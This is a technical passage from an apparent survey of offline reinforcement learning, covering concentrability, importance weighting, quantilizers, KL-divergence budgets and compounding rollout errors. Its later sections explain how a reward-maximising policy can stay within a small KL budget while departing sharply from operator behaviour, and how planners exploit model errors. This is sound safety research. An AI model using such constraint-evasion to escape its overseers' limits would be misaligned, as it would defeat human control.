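$$d_t^{\pi}(s,a)\le C_{\text{traj}}\,d_t^{\mu}(s,a).$$

This holds for every pair at every step, which proves the claim. The proof works without a Markov state or a memoryless logging policy, so it also applies to the haulage log. In that log, a policy that always drives A–J–D has a $C_{\text{sa}}$ of 2, because half of the lorries make each of its two choices, but its $C_{\text{traj}}$ is infinite.

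How far apart the two ratios are depends on whether different paths lead to the same state. Take a process with 20 steps and two actions at each, a logging policy that tosses a fair coin every time, and a new policy that follows one fixed plan. The plan has probability 1 under the new policy and $2^{-20}$ under the logging policy, so $C_{\text{traj}}$ is $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, whatever the state records. $C_{\text{sa}}$ depends on the state:

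| What the state records besides the step number | $C_{\text{sa}}$ | $C_{\text{traj}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1,048,576 |
| The last four choices | 32 | 1,048,576 |
| All earlier choices | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

In the first row, all paths merge after every step, and half of the recorded runs make the plan's next choice. In the last row, the states form a binary tree whose paths never merge, so only one run in $2^{20}$ reaches the plan's final pair. The middle row falls between these two because a state with four choices plus the next action covers five consecutive choices, which have $2^5=32$ possible sequences.

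Programs that write text one word or word fragment at a time usually belong in the last row. Their state is all the text so far, so state-action concentrability essentially reduces to trajectory concentrability, as *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* points out. In a robotics task where many paths can lead to the same Markov state, the two can differ exponentially.

### Reweighting recorded runs

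Trajectory concentrability matters most when we try to judge a new policy directly from recorded runs, without a model. The standard way is importance weighting. We count a recorded run more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[R(\tau)]=\mathbb E_\mu[w(\tau)R(\tau)],\qquad w(\tau)=\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\mu(\tau)}=\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

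Here $R(\tau)$ is the total reward. The transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel and we don't need to know them. If we know the probability that the logging policy assigned to each action given the full history, we can use those probabilities in the denominator, and the method works even when the state is not Markov.

However, the weights vary enormously. In the example with 20 coin tosses, a run has weight 1,048,576 if it matches the plan exactly and 0 otherwise. With 10,000 recorded runs, the chance that any of them matches is about 1%. The estimate is right on average, but it is useless in any one dataset because it is zero about 99% of the time and, when there is a match, about 105 times the reward of the matching run.

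Milder departures cause the same problem after more steps. For the policy that picks the first action with probability 0.6, the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per step. Dividing the number of runs by this average gives a common rule-of-thumb estimate of how many ordinary runs they are worth. By this estimate, 10,000 runs are worth about 4,600 after 20 steps, 200 after 100 steps and 4 after 200 steps.

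Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, gave this growth its name, the "curse of horizon". A partial remedy is to weight each reward only by the choices made up to that point, which reduces the variance but doesn't remove the exponential growth. Their own remedy is to weight single state-action pairs by occupancy:

$$\text{average reward of }\pi=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^{\mu}}\!\left[\frac{d^{\pi}(s)}{d^{\mu}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}\;r(s,a)\right].$$

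Weighting each step separately avoids multiplying ratios over the whole trajectory. A step's weight is the ratio of how often the two policies visit the state, times the ratio of their probabilities of taking the action. For example, suppose an agent moves around a circle of states. The logging policy steps clockwise with probability 0.6 and otherwise counterclockwise, while the new policy steps counterclockwise with probability 0.6 and otherwise clockwise. Over 100 steps, the average squared weight of a whole trajectory is about 5 million. By symmetry, though, both policies visit every state equally often in the long run, so the first ratio in a step's weight is 1. The second is either 1.5 or 0.67, so the average squared weight of a step is about 1.17 however long the run is.

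Nobody knows the ratio $d^{\pi}(s)/d^{\mu}(s)$ in advance, so Liu and colleagues estimate it from a consistency condition. For any state $s'$, the earlier state's ratio times the action ratio, averaged over all recorded transitions into $s'$, must equal the ratio at $s'$. They search for a function that violates this condition as little as possible under a large set of tests. The condition requires the state to be Markov, and the logging policy must visit every state. As we have seen, occupancy weighting loses its advantage when the state is the whole history.

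### Learning from totals

Occupancy weighting requires a recorded reward for each step. Many logs contain only the total for each run, like the haulage firm's trip durations. Let $f(s,a)$ be the error, on a state-action pair, of a reward function learned from such totals, and $f(\tau)$ the sum of these errors along a trajectory. The obvious way to bound the error for a new policy is to multiply the error on the log by $C_{\text{traj}}$. The previous section described a result from *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that replaces this factor with a much smaller one. Its name is the Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma, and in symbols it reads

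$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[f(\tau)^2\big]\;\lesssim\;H^3\,C_{\text{sa}}\;\mathbb E_\mu\big[f(\tau)^2\big],$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The result is surprising because large errors on single steps can cancel in the total.

The original proof classifies states as good or bad. A state is good if, among the recorded runs that pass through it, the summed error before it and the summed error after it both vary little. With a Markov state and a memoryless logging policy, bad states can't be common in the log, because large variation on either side would make the total error vary widely too. Bad states are then also rare under the new policy, up to a factor of $C_{\text{sa}}$, so most of its runs pass only through good states, where errors can't build up.

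Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, found a shorter proof. Let $g(s_t)$ be the average error still to come when the logging policy continues from $s_t$, with $g(s_H)=0$ at the end. Define the surprise at step $t$ as

$$\Delta_t=f(s_t,a_t)+g(s_{t+1})-g(s_t).$$

The total error is then $g(s_0)$ plus the sum of the surprises. Under the logging policy, each surprise averages zero whatever happened before, because the future depends only on the current state. The cross terms therefore vanish when we square the total:

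$$\mathbb E_\mu\big[f(\tau)^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[g(s_0)^2\big]+\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb E_\mu\big[\Delta_t^2\big].$$

There is nothing left to cancel, so if the total error is small, every surprise must be small. Each surprise also involves only a single transition, so moving from the logging policy to the new one costs a ratio of pairs, never a ratio of trajectories. The result is

$$\big(\mathbb E_\pi[f(\tau)]\big)^2\le\Big(1+\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\chi^2_t\Big)\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[f(\tau)^2\big]\le H\,C_{\text{sa}}\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[f(\tau)^2\big],$$

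where $\chi^2_t$ is the average of $d_t^{\pi}/d_t^{\mu}$ under the new policy, minus 1. The factor is $H$ instead of $H^3$. In exchange, the bound covers only the average error under the new policy, whereas the original lemma also limits how much the error varies from run to run. The average is all we need for an expected total reward.

In the example with 20 coin tosses and one state per step, each $\chi^2_t$ is 1, so the factor is 21 instead of 1,048,576. A planner can come close to this limit. Suppose the two actions are equally good at every step, but the learned function overestimates one by 0.1 and underestimates the other by 0.1. In the recorded runs, these errors partly cancel, and a typical total is off by about 0.45. The plan with the highest predicted total takes the overestimated action every time and is off by 2. Model exploitation still happens here, but the ratio between these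 two errors grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

The haulage log shows that the lemma's bound can fail when the logging policy isn't memoryless. The one-hour errors on each leg cancelled on both recorded routes, so $\mathbb E_\mu[f(\tau)^2]$ was zero, yet the prediction for A–J–D was two hours off. With a $C_{\text{sa}}$ of 2, the lemma would have ruled this out, but it doesn't apply because the error on the leg out of J depends on where the lorry came from.

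### What the reward bound assumes

The lemma leads to a guarantee for a reward function $\hat r$ fitted to recorded totals by least squares. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\;\lesssim\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$J(\pi)$ is the true expected total reward, scaled so that no total exceeds 1. $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the expected total under the learned reward function, $\mathcal R$ is the set of candidate reward functions, and $n$ is the number of recorded runs. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows with $H^3C_{\text{sa}}$ and does not depend on $C_{\text{traj}}$.

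The bound assumes that the total is a sum of rewards that each depend on one state-action pair, that the state is Markov, and that the true reward function is among the candidates. Both sides of the inequality also use the true transitions, so the bound doesn't include the additional error of a planner that uses a learned transition model.

The bound for a policy fixed in advance uses that policy's own $C_{\text{sa}}$. A planner that searches for the highest predicted reward might choose any policy in its search space, so its guarantee has to use the largest $C_{\text{sa}}$ among them. The usual way to avoid this is pessimism, in which the learner scores each policy by the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. The data then only need to cover the best policy.

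*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (by Ren and Xie) works out the exact price of recording only totals for such a pessimistic learner. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most about

$$H^2\sqrt{C_{\text{sa}}/n},$$

up to logarithmic factors, if the candidate functions are rich enough. No method can improve on the dependence on $H$ and $n$. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ runs when coverage is good. The known lower limit for logs with a reward at every step is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so the price of recording only totals is one extra factor of $H$. Doubling a plan from 20 to 40 steps multiplies the required number of runs by 16. If the requirement grew with $C_{\text{traj}}$ under coin tosses, it would rise a millionfold.

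People can also provide enough information by saying which of two runs is better. Ren and Xie obtain the same dependence on $H$ and $C_{\text{sa}}$ from such comparisons, apart from constants that depend on how noisy the judgments are.

### When every step has to succeed

Good per-step support is no longer enough when the outcome isn't a sum over steps, such as when a run succeeds only if every step does. For example, a combination lock with 20 binary dials opens only if every dial is set correctly. A log of random attempts covers both settings of every dial thousands of times, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2 for the correct combination. But if the log records only whether the lock opened, nearly every entry is a failure, and a failure provides almost no information about any single dial.

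Ren and Xie prove that this difficulty is unavoidable. For a family of such problems with deterministic transitions and $C_{\text{sa}}$ at most 2, the expected shortfall of any learner, in the worst case, is at least

$$\tfrac14\left(1-n\,2^{1-H}\right).$$

With 20 steps and 10,000 runs, this is about 0.245, almost the same as with no data. They also define a coefficient $\kappa$ that measures how well the rewards of individual steps can be inferred from outcomes. It compares how much two candidate reward functions differ at each step with how much their predicted outcomes differ. Two locks with different correct settings on every dial differ at all 20 steps, but their predicted outcomes differ for only two of the 1,048,576 combinations, so $\kappa$ is at least 10 million. They show that learning remains feasible when $\kappa$ and a similar coefficient for the planning calculation are moderate.

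Safety often has this all-or-nothing form, since one accident is enough to spoil a plan. But a log of accident-free runs is more informative than a log of failed attempts on a lock, because a run succeeds only if every step in it does. If success at a step depends only on the state-action pair and involves no chance, one safe run shows that every pair in it is safe, so any plan made only of such pairs is also safe. This inference requires a Markov state, as the example of the tall lorry and the low bridge showed. The hard case is a log in which most runs fail and nobody recorded which step failed.

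### Whole trajectories don't always help

As the previous section mentioned, Jia and colleagues found that complete trajectories can be no better than separate transitions for evaluating a policy. In their worst case, the learner has only two candidate value functions, one of them correct, and $C_{\text{sa}}$ grows no faster than $H^3$. Even so, the number of recorded trajectories any method needs grows exponentially with $H$.

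The learner lacks Bellman completeness. A set of candidate value functions is Bellman complete if, for every candidate, adding the reward for one step to the candidate's expected value at the next state gives a function that is also in the set. Standard methods repeat this calculation many times. Without completeness, the result may be unlike any candidate, even though the correct function is in the set.

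The example has three kinds of state. Under the policy in question, the agent moves from kind 1 to kind 2 to kind 3 and then stays there. The logging policy nearly always takes a different action, which keeps the agent in the same kind of state with probability 1/2 and otherwise sends it to kind 3. Kinds 1 and 2 therefore become rare in the log, but this does no harm because the policy in question leaves both within two steps.

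The learner has trouble if it can't tell kinds 1 and 2 apart. Both candidates give the two kinds the same values, and there are so many states that hardly any appears twice in the data. The learner can do no better than treat the two kinds as one group. Most recorded states in that group are of kind 1, from which the policy moves to kind 2, so the agent appears to stay in the group at almost every step. Treating the kinds as one group therefore gives a probability of at least about 3% that the agent is in the group at the end of 20 steps, while in the log the probability is around one in a million. The learner needs data about a part of the process that the policy never visits, and the log has almost none.

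In the original example, complete trajectories would reveal the answer, because two consecutive steps show which kind of state the agent was in. Jia and colleagues therefore insert many extra steps between the original ones. At each extra step, one action leaves the state unchanged and the other replaces it with a random draw from the states in the log. The logging policy chooses between them with equal probability, so it almost certainly makes at least one replacement before the next original step. After a replacement, the earlier part of the trajectory carries no information about the later part. The gates in Jajoo's corridor removed information about earlier steps in much the same way.

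This is consistent with the Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma, which concerns the rewards along a trajectory. After recovering the step rewards from the totals, a learner still has to work out what a policy will achieve, and Ren and Xie assume completeness for this part. Jia and colleagues note that a learner can also avoid the problem by choosing from a set of complete models of the process that includes the correct one. The amount of data it needs then depends on $C_{\text{sa}}$ and the size of the set. For many tasks, the set would have to be prohibitively large.

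### Sampling from the top fraction

A designer can limit departures from the log in advance rather than estimate how much harm they do. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one way to do this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a system that is tasked with making money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Because the system's objective leaves out something the operators care about, the highest-scoring action may be disastrous.

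Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those of a competent person. It ranks the actions by the stated objective and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ picks from the best tenth. It can make no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. If $c$ is any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody thought to write down, then

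$$\mathbb E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\;\le\;\frac1q\,\mathbb E_{\text{trusted}}[c].$$

If one in 10,000 trusted actions leads to an accident, at most one in 1,000 of this quantilizer's actions does. When the quantilizer chooses among whole plans, the bound is $C_{\text{traj}} \le 1/q$, where $C_{\text{traj}}$ is computed with the trusted policy in place of the logging policy.

A designer might prefer to apply the rule at each step, because ranking actions is easier than ranking complete plans, but the bound then grows by a factor of $1/q$ with every step. With $q=0.5$ at each of 20 steps, the bound on the expected cost is $2^{20}$ times the trusted cost, which gives no practical protection. Suppose the trusted policy tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between two actions, one scoring 1 and the other 0. The stepwise quantilizer always takes the action that scores 1, so it carries out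 a single plan with certainty, while the trusted policy follows that plan with probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. If that is the only plan that ends in disaster, the quantilizer's expected cost equals the bound.

| Rule | Largest factor for any plan | Average score out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 1 | 10.0 |
| Top 96.6% at each step | 2 | 10.4 |
| Top half of whole plans | 2 | 11.8 |
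| Top tenth of whole plans | 10 | 13.9 |
| Top half at each step | 1,048,576 | 20.0 |

The stepwise rule has to use $q=0.966$ at every step to keep the total factor at 2, and it then scores hardly better than the trusted policy. Choosing among whole plans gives a higher score under the same limit, but the score never comes close to the full 20 because plans that good are very rare under the trusted policy.

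The factor of $2^{20}$ is a worst case for costs that depend on the combination of steps. If the cost is a sum over state-action pairs, only occupancy matters, and $C_{\text{sa}}$ replaces $C_{\text{traj}}$. Here $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2, so the stepwise quantilizer can at most double such a cost. Machine wear that depends only on the current movement would be a cost of this kind. Harm from a drug that accumulates in the body would not be, unless the state records how much of the drug is already there.

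*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to Markov decision processes by adding a penalty term to the reward. The resulting policy can always be memoryless, and the post gives an algorithm that finds it in polynomial time. The approach generalises an earlier one for repeated games that assumes the costs are independent.

### Budgets for total departure

A more common limit uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how strongly a new policy's trajectories differ from those of a base policy. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. As with importance weights, the transitions cancel, and the logarithm turns the product over steps into a sum:

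$$D(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\ln\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\mu(\tau)}\right]=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}\right].$$

This quantity is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Developers of language models often subtract a multiple of it from the reward during training. Yuan and colleagues, for example, write their training objective in this form, with one term per word fragment.

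Small divergences at each step add up quickly. Replacing a fair coin with one that lands heads 72% of the time adds 0.1 nats of KL divergence per toss, or 10 nats over 100 tosses. Conditioning the base policy's distribution on an event of base probability $p$ makes the event certain with the least possible divergence, $\ln(1/p)$ nats. Ten nats are therefore enough to guarantee an event with a base probability of $e^{-10}$, or about 0.0045%. The same divergence can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 76%.

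Even a tight limit on the whole plan's divergence doesn't cap the probability ratio for any single trajectory, because the divergence is an average over trajectories. A total of only 0.1 nats allows an event's probability to rise from one in a million to about 1.2%, a factor of nearly 12,000. A quantilizer with $q=0.9$ over whole plans also has a divergence of at most about 0.1 nats, but it can't raise any event's probability by more than a ninth of its base value.

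Budgets for whole trajectories also share the weakness of density thresholds. When each step is a fair coin toss, committing to any single 20-step plan uses $20\ln 2$, or 13.9 nats, of the budget, whether or not the plan is dangerous. If only location matters, the budget penalises harmless new combinations as heavily as harmful ones.

### A base policy that is only a prediction

The discussion so far has assumed a trustworthy base policy, but in practice the base policy is usually a learned prediction of what trustworthy people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) says that all the leading language models of the time were trained to earn reward while staying close to a base policy of this kind. It argues that requiring a system to stay close fails when the base policy is a Bayesian predictor, which keeps many hypotheses about people's behaviour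 and weights them by how well they fit the evidence. In an unfamiliar situation, the predictor must give some probability to actions that the people would never take, and a system trained to maximise reward will exploit this.

When a predictor is a mixture of hypotheses about an operator, a policy can depart from the operator's behavior at every step and still have a small total divergence from the predictor. Suppose the operator would never take a certain action, but the situation is new, and the predictor gives a weight of 1% to the hypothesis that the operator takes it at every step. Taking the action 100 times in a row then has a probability of at least 1% under the predictor. A policy that does so has infinite divergence from the real operator, but its divergence from the predictor is at most $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, and the same bound holds for a million steps. If the other hypotheses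 all give the action zero probability, the first step contributes the full 4.6 nats. All the weight then moves to the 1% hypothesis, so later steps add no divergence from the predictor.

Limiting the total doesn't help here, because the total is small. The problem is that the base policy, like the haulage log, is a mixture of rules. In the log, the mixture hid that a combination of familiar steps had never occurred. Here, it makes a long sequence that the operator would never carry out look fairly ordinary.

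A commenter on the forum post *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* suggested that strange behaviour with a low divergence might still look strange in a high-level summary, while desirable behaviour would look more normal. A check could then compare summaries instead of individual steps. The commenter added that the idea would need testing, and that it isn't obvious whether strange summaries would also be improbable.

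Cohen and colleagues propose a theoretical alternative, the principle "Don’t do anything I mightn’t do". For the operator above, it would plausibly mean rejecting the action if any credible hypothesis predicts that the operator wouldn't take it. The predictor's 1% would no longer be enough to allow it. But in an unfamiliar situation, credible hypotheses may disagree about every available action, and the rule would then permit none of them.

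## Prediction errors that build up in long rollouts

A learned model usually predicts one step at a time. To predict where a 50-step plan leads, a planner gives the model the current state and the first action, then feeds each predicted state back in with the next action. The resulting sequence is a rollout. Only its first state is real, so an error at one step becomes part of the input to the next. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* that the model may then have to predict from a "fake" input, a state that cannot occur in reality and that its training did not prepare it for.

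### How fast the error grows

Suppose the real process is deterministic, with $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$, and the model predicts $\hat s_{t+1}=\hat f(\hat s_t,a_t)$. Both start from the same state and go through the same actions. Let $D_t$ be the distance between the real and the predicted state after $t$ steps. We need two assumptions. The model's one-step error at the predicted states is at most $e$. The real process has Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that two states a distance $d$ apart are at most $Ld$ apart after the same action. Then

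$$D_{t+1}\le\|\hat f(\hat s_t,a_t)-f(\hat s_t,a_t)\|+\|f(\hat s_t,a_t)-f(s_t,a_t)\|\le e+L\,D_t .$$

The first term is the new error, and the second is the old error after the process has stretched or shrunk it. Since $D_0=0$, repeating this for $H$ steps gives

$$D_H\le e\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1})=e\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1},$$

or simply $eH$ when $L=1$. With $e=0.01$, the bound depends heavily on $L$:

| Lipschitz constant | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
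|---|---|---|---|
| $L=1.1$ | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |
| $L=1$ | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| $L=0.9$ | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A pole balanced on a fingertip behaves like the first row, because a slight difference in tilt soon becomes a large one. In the last row, old errors fade, as they do for a ball settling in a bowl, and the total never exceeds $e/(1-L)$. The one-step error is the same in every row, so testing a model on single steps doesn't show how far ahead it can predict.

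The derivation also works with the model's Lipschitz constant in place of the real process's, provided that $e$ bounds the error at the real states. *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models* (2025) proves a related bound and trains the model to be less sensitive to small changes in its input. This training can lower the model's constant but not that of the real process. If the real process moves neighbouring states apart and the model doesn't, the model must mispredict some of them.

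For random processes, the standard result is the simulation lemma, which compares expected total rewards. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ again be the largest total variation distance between the true and the learned next-state distributions. Then for any policy $\pi$

$$|J_{\hat P}(\pi)-J_P(\pi)|\le\delta\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

The proof replaces the model's transitions with the true ones, one step at a time. Changing the transition at step $t$ alters the next state with probability at most $\delta$, and a different next state can affect only the $H-1-t$ rewards still to come. Adding up these effects over all steps gives the bound. With $\delta=0.01$, the prediction can be off by up to 12.25 out of 50 for 50 steps, and by up to 49.5 out of 100 for 100 steps.

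In this proof, $\delta$ only has to hold at the state-action pairs that the model's own rollouts visit. A per-step support check that guaranteed a small $\delta$ there would therefore give a guarantee for the whole plan. But if a deterministic model places a robot even one millimetre from where it will be, the total variation distance is 1, the maximum. For such models we have to use the recursion, where the result depends on $L$.

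### Errors that a search selects

These bounds assume that every error pushes in the same direction. Errors in random directions partly cancel. If $L=1$ and a coin toss decides whether the error at each step is $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, the typical size of the total error grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after 50 steps it is about 0.07 instead of 0.5.

A planner undoes this cancellation. Suppose it chooses between two equally good actions at every step, each with its own random error, and takes the one with the better predicted result. Three times out of four, at least one of the errors favours the plan, so the average error per step is 0.005 in the plan's favour. The total is 0.25 after 50 steps, and with ten actions to choose from, it is close to the worst case of 0.5. Over 5,000 steps, random errors typically add up to about 0.7, while the errors selected by the planner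 with two actions add up to 25. Selected errors grow linearly with the number of steps, as the selected reward errors did in the previous section. A model can therefore look much more accurate when tested on randomly chosen plans than it is on the plan a search returns.

Random errors cancel less when the process amplifies them. With $L=1.1$, errors of 0.01 with independent random signs typically add up to about 2.6 after 50 steps if each step multiplies every difference by the full $L$.

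### The predicted trajectory can stay near the data when the real one doesn't

A support check on a plan can only use predicted states, since the real ones don't exist yet. Suppose a delivery cart has to drive 50 metres along a path that extends 40 centimetres to either side of its centre line. In the recordings, drivers kept close to the centre. The model leaves out a slight slope that pushes the cart one centimetre sideways per metre. If the plan is to drive straight ahead, every predicted state is on the centre line, where the data are densest, so the plan passes any per-step check, but the real cart leaves the path just after 40 metres.

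Models tend to predict familiar states even when those predictions are wrong, as in the failed plans that Tian and colleagues studied. A rollout can also drift away from the data when the real trajectory would have stayed close to it, and the support check then rejects a good plan.

Since the real state lies within $D_t$ of the predicted one, a check could account for the accumulated error by requiring good data coverage everywhere within that distance. With $e=0.01$ and $L=0.9$, a margin of 0.1 is enough for a plan of any length, but with $L=1.1$, the required margin keeps growing and soon exceeds the region that any dataset covers well. Engineers also have to estimate $L$ from the same data, because it describes the real process.

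New observations also limit the error. If the cart measures its position and replans every five metres, it stays within about five centimetres of its predicted position. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several methods that return to observed evidence like this, and concludes that none of the available remedies eliminates compounding errors. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes the build-up of errors inside a rollout from what happens once the system acts and each action changes the next real observation. A system that reacts badly to its own mistakes can then amplify them, even if it predicts only one step ahead.

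### Copying an expert

Imitation learning researchers have studied this second kind of build-up for years. They train a policy on recordings of an expert, usually by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict the expert's action in each state. The policy observes the real state at every step, so it needs no model of the environment. But a wrong action can take it to a state the expert never visited, where its next action is likely to be wrong too.

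Ross and Bagnell gave the classic analysis in 2010. Suppose the program errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the states the expert visits, and each step is worth up to 1. The chance of at least one mistake in $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$, and a run with a mistake loses at most its $H$ rewards, so the expected loss is at most $H^2\varepsilon$. For example, suppose the program earns 1 per step until its first mistake and nothing from then on. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, it loses on average 4.9 of 100 points in 100 steps and 18.8 of 200 in 200 steps, nearly four times as much. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that the bound is tight even for processes with only three states.

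They also show that a program can often do better than the quadratic bound suggests. That bound multiplies a mistake rate per step by the number of steps $H$, whereas their analysis controls behaviour over the whole trajectory. The reason is clearest when the expert always does the same thing in the same state. Suppose a candidate policy would depart from the expert at some point in a fraction $p$ of trajectories. The chance that it agrees with all $n$ recorded trajectories is $(1-p)^n\le e^{-pn}$. With a million candidates and 10,000 recordings, there is at most a 1% chance that any candidate with $p$ above about 0.0018 agrees with every recording. This calculation doesn't involve the number of steps. If $R$ is the largest possible total reward, the expected loss is at most $pR$, so it grows linearly with $H$ when every step carries a reward and not at all when the total is fixed.

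This argument requires the program to use the same rule at every step. If it learns a separate rule for each step, the number of candidates grows exponentially with $H$, the logarithm of that number grows linearly, and the loss again grows quadratically with $H$. The loss also grows quadratically for some experts who act randomly. Foster and colleagues varied the task length in experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, and found that the program's loss relative to the expert, adjusted for length, did not grow.

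The argument also needs a program that can match the expert's actions exactly. That is possible when the actions are chess moves or words, but generally not when they are real numbers, such as steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give an example in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. A program can learn a smooth function from $n$ examples to within an error of about $1/n$, but its output is almost never exactly right, so by the measure used in the earlier analyses, it makes a mistake at almost every step.

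They then prove that small errors can grow exponentially. In their worst case, the loss is at least proportional to $1.05^H$ times the error on the expert's data, up to a fixed ceiling. The factor is about 11 at 50 steps and 130 at 100. This is surprising because the process is stable. The effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially if the program takes a fixed sequence of actions, and it also dies away when the expert is in control.

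The trouble comes from how the program reacts to deviations. Suppose two machines have controls that work in opposite directions, and on both, a deviation halves by itself at every step. On the first machine, a correction of 0.6 times the deviation shrinks it to a tenth of its size. On the second, the same correction adds to the remaining half and makes the deviation 1.1 times as large. In the paper's construction, the learner doesn't have enough data to tell which of two such processes it faces. Doing nothing would be stable on both but wouldn't copy the expert.

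| Setting | How the loss can grow with $H$ |
|---|---|
| Fixed mistake rate per step, reward at every step | Quadratically |
| Exact copying possible, deterministic expert, one rule for all steps | Linearly, or not at all if the total reward is fixed |
| Continuous actions, stable but unknown process, smooth and simple imitator | Exponentially, up to a ceiling |
| Continuous actions, expert data spread widely enough | Only to a limited extent |

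The exponential result covers every algorithm that learns only from recordings, as long as the policy it produces is smooth and has no memory, and any noise the policy adds does not depend on the state. Other policies can avoid this exponential growth in error. In simulations of the hard case, policies that drew their actions from a diffusion model did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and they improved further when they carried out four or eight actions before observing the state again. Carrying out several actions between observations gives a stable process time to damp the error. If the process may be unstable, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth without further interaction.

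The last row matters for support checks because an expert who never strays provides no data on how to recover, so the recordings need enough variation around the expert's path to show how to correct small deviations. The walking-robot experiments of Foster and colleagues also show that the exponential case is not typical of every task with continuous actions.

### Penalties and early stopping

Engineers can't observe the gap between a rollout and reality in advance, but they can look for steps where the model is likely to be wrong. The usual method trains an ensemble, several models fitted to the same data from different random starting points, and uses their predictions to estimate the uncertainty. Two well-known offline methods from 2020 use this estimate differently. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward of each transition,

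$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets its weight. MOReL, as designed in theory, ends the rollout in a state with a strongly negative value as soon as the model's error exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a 50-step plan earns 1 per step and contains one very uncertain step. With a penalty of 5 for that step, MOPO scores the plan at 45 and ranks it above a safe plan worth 40. MOReL ends the plan at that step, so nothing after it counts. If every step is instead slightly uncertain, with a penalty of 0.2 each, MOPO deducts 10 in all, while MOReL deducts nothing as long as each step is below its threshold. MOPO's penalties add up, much as errors do at $L=1$. Neither method tests whether the whole sequence has support or accounts for a process that amplifies early errors.

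Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured prediction errors along rollouts. They trained policies inside a model without any penalty and picked the five whose predicted rewards most exceeded their real ones. They then loaded each state and action from these policies' rollouts into the true simulator and compared the real next state with the predicted one. The errors came in spikes rather than rising steadily with distance from the data, and a rollout could return to valid states after a spike.

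This is evidence about the one-step error $e$ at the predicted states. The test didn't measure the accumulated gap $D_t$, because the simulator restarted from the predicted state every time. A rollout that returns to valid states may still differ from the trajectory that the same actions would produce in reality.

The uncertainty estimates were better at detecting prediction errors than at detecting unfamiliar states. The standard deviation across the ensemble was higher for a step from the worst tenth of prediction errors than for an ordinary step 90% of the time. For the tenth of steps farthest from the data, the figure was 79%. Some states far from the data had low uncertainty, and the model could be accurate there. This helps a planner that only needs accurate predictions, but it makes ensemble disagreement a poor substitute for a support check if the purpose is to keep the plan close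 to what people have done before.

Lu and colleagues also found that longer rollouts often helped when combined with larger penalties. With 20-step rollouts and a single setting for all tasks, the average score was 43% higher than MOPO's, even though MOPO used at most five steps and had separate settings for each task. In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) track the error accumulated along the rollout and stop when it grows too large. This comes closer to measuring $D_t$ than a threshold on single steps does, but it depends on the uncertainty estimates, which *Towards Safe World Models* warns can be unreliable.

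### Predicting several steps at once

Another approach is to feed the model fewer of its own predictions. Asadi and colleagues train a separate function for each number of steps up to $H$. The function for $h$ steps takes the real starting state and the first $h$ actions, and predicts the state at the end directly:

$$\hat s_h=\hat T_h(s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{h-1}).$$

The multi-step model uses its intermediate predictions only to choose the next action, never as the starting point for another prediction. This shrinks the main term in the bound on reward-prediction error from $H(H-1)/2$ to $H-1$ times the same constant. For $H = 50$ steps, the multiplier falls from 1,225 to 49. A second, typically smaller term still grows quadratically with $H$. In three simple control tasks with up to eight steps of prediction, the multi-step model did at least as well as the one-step model.

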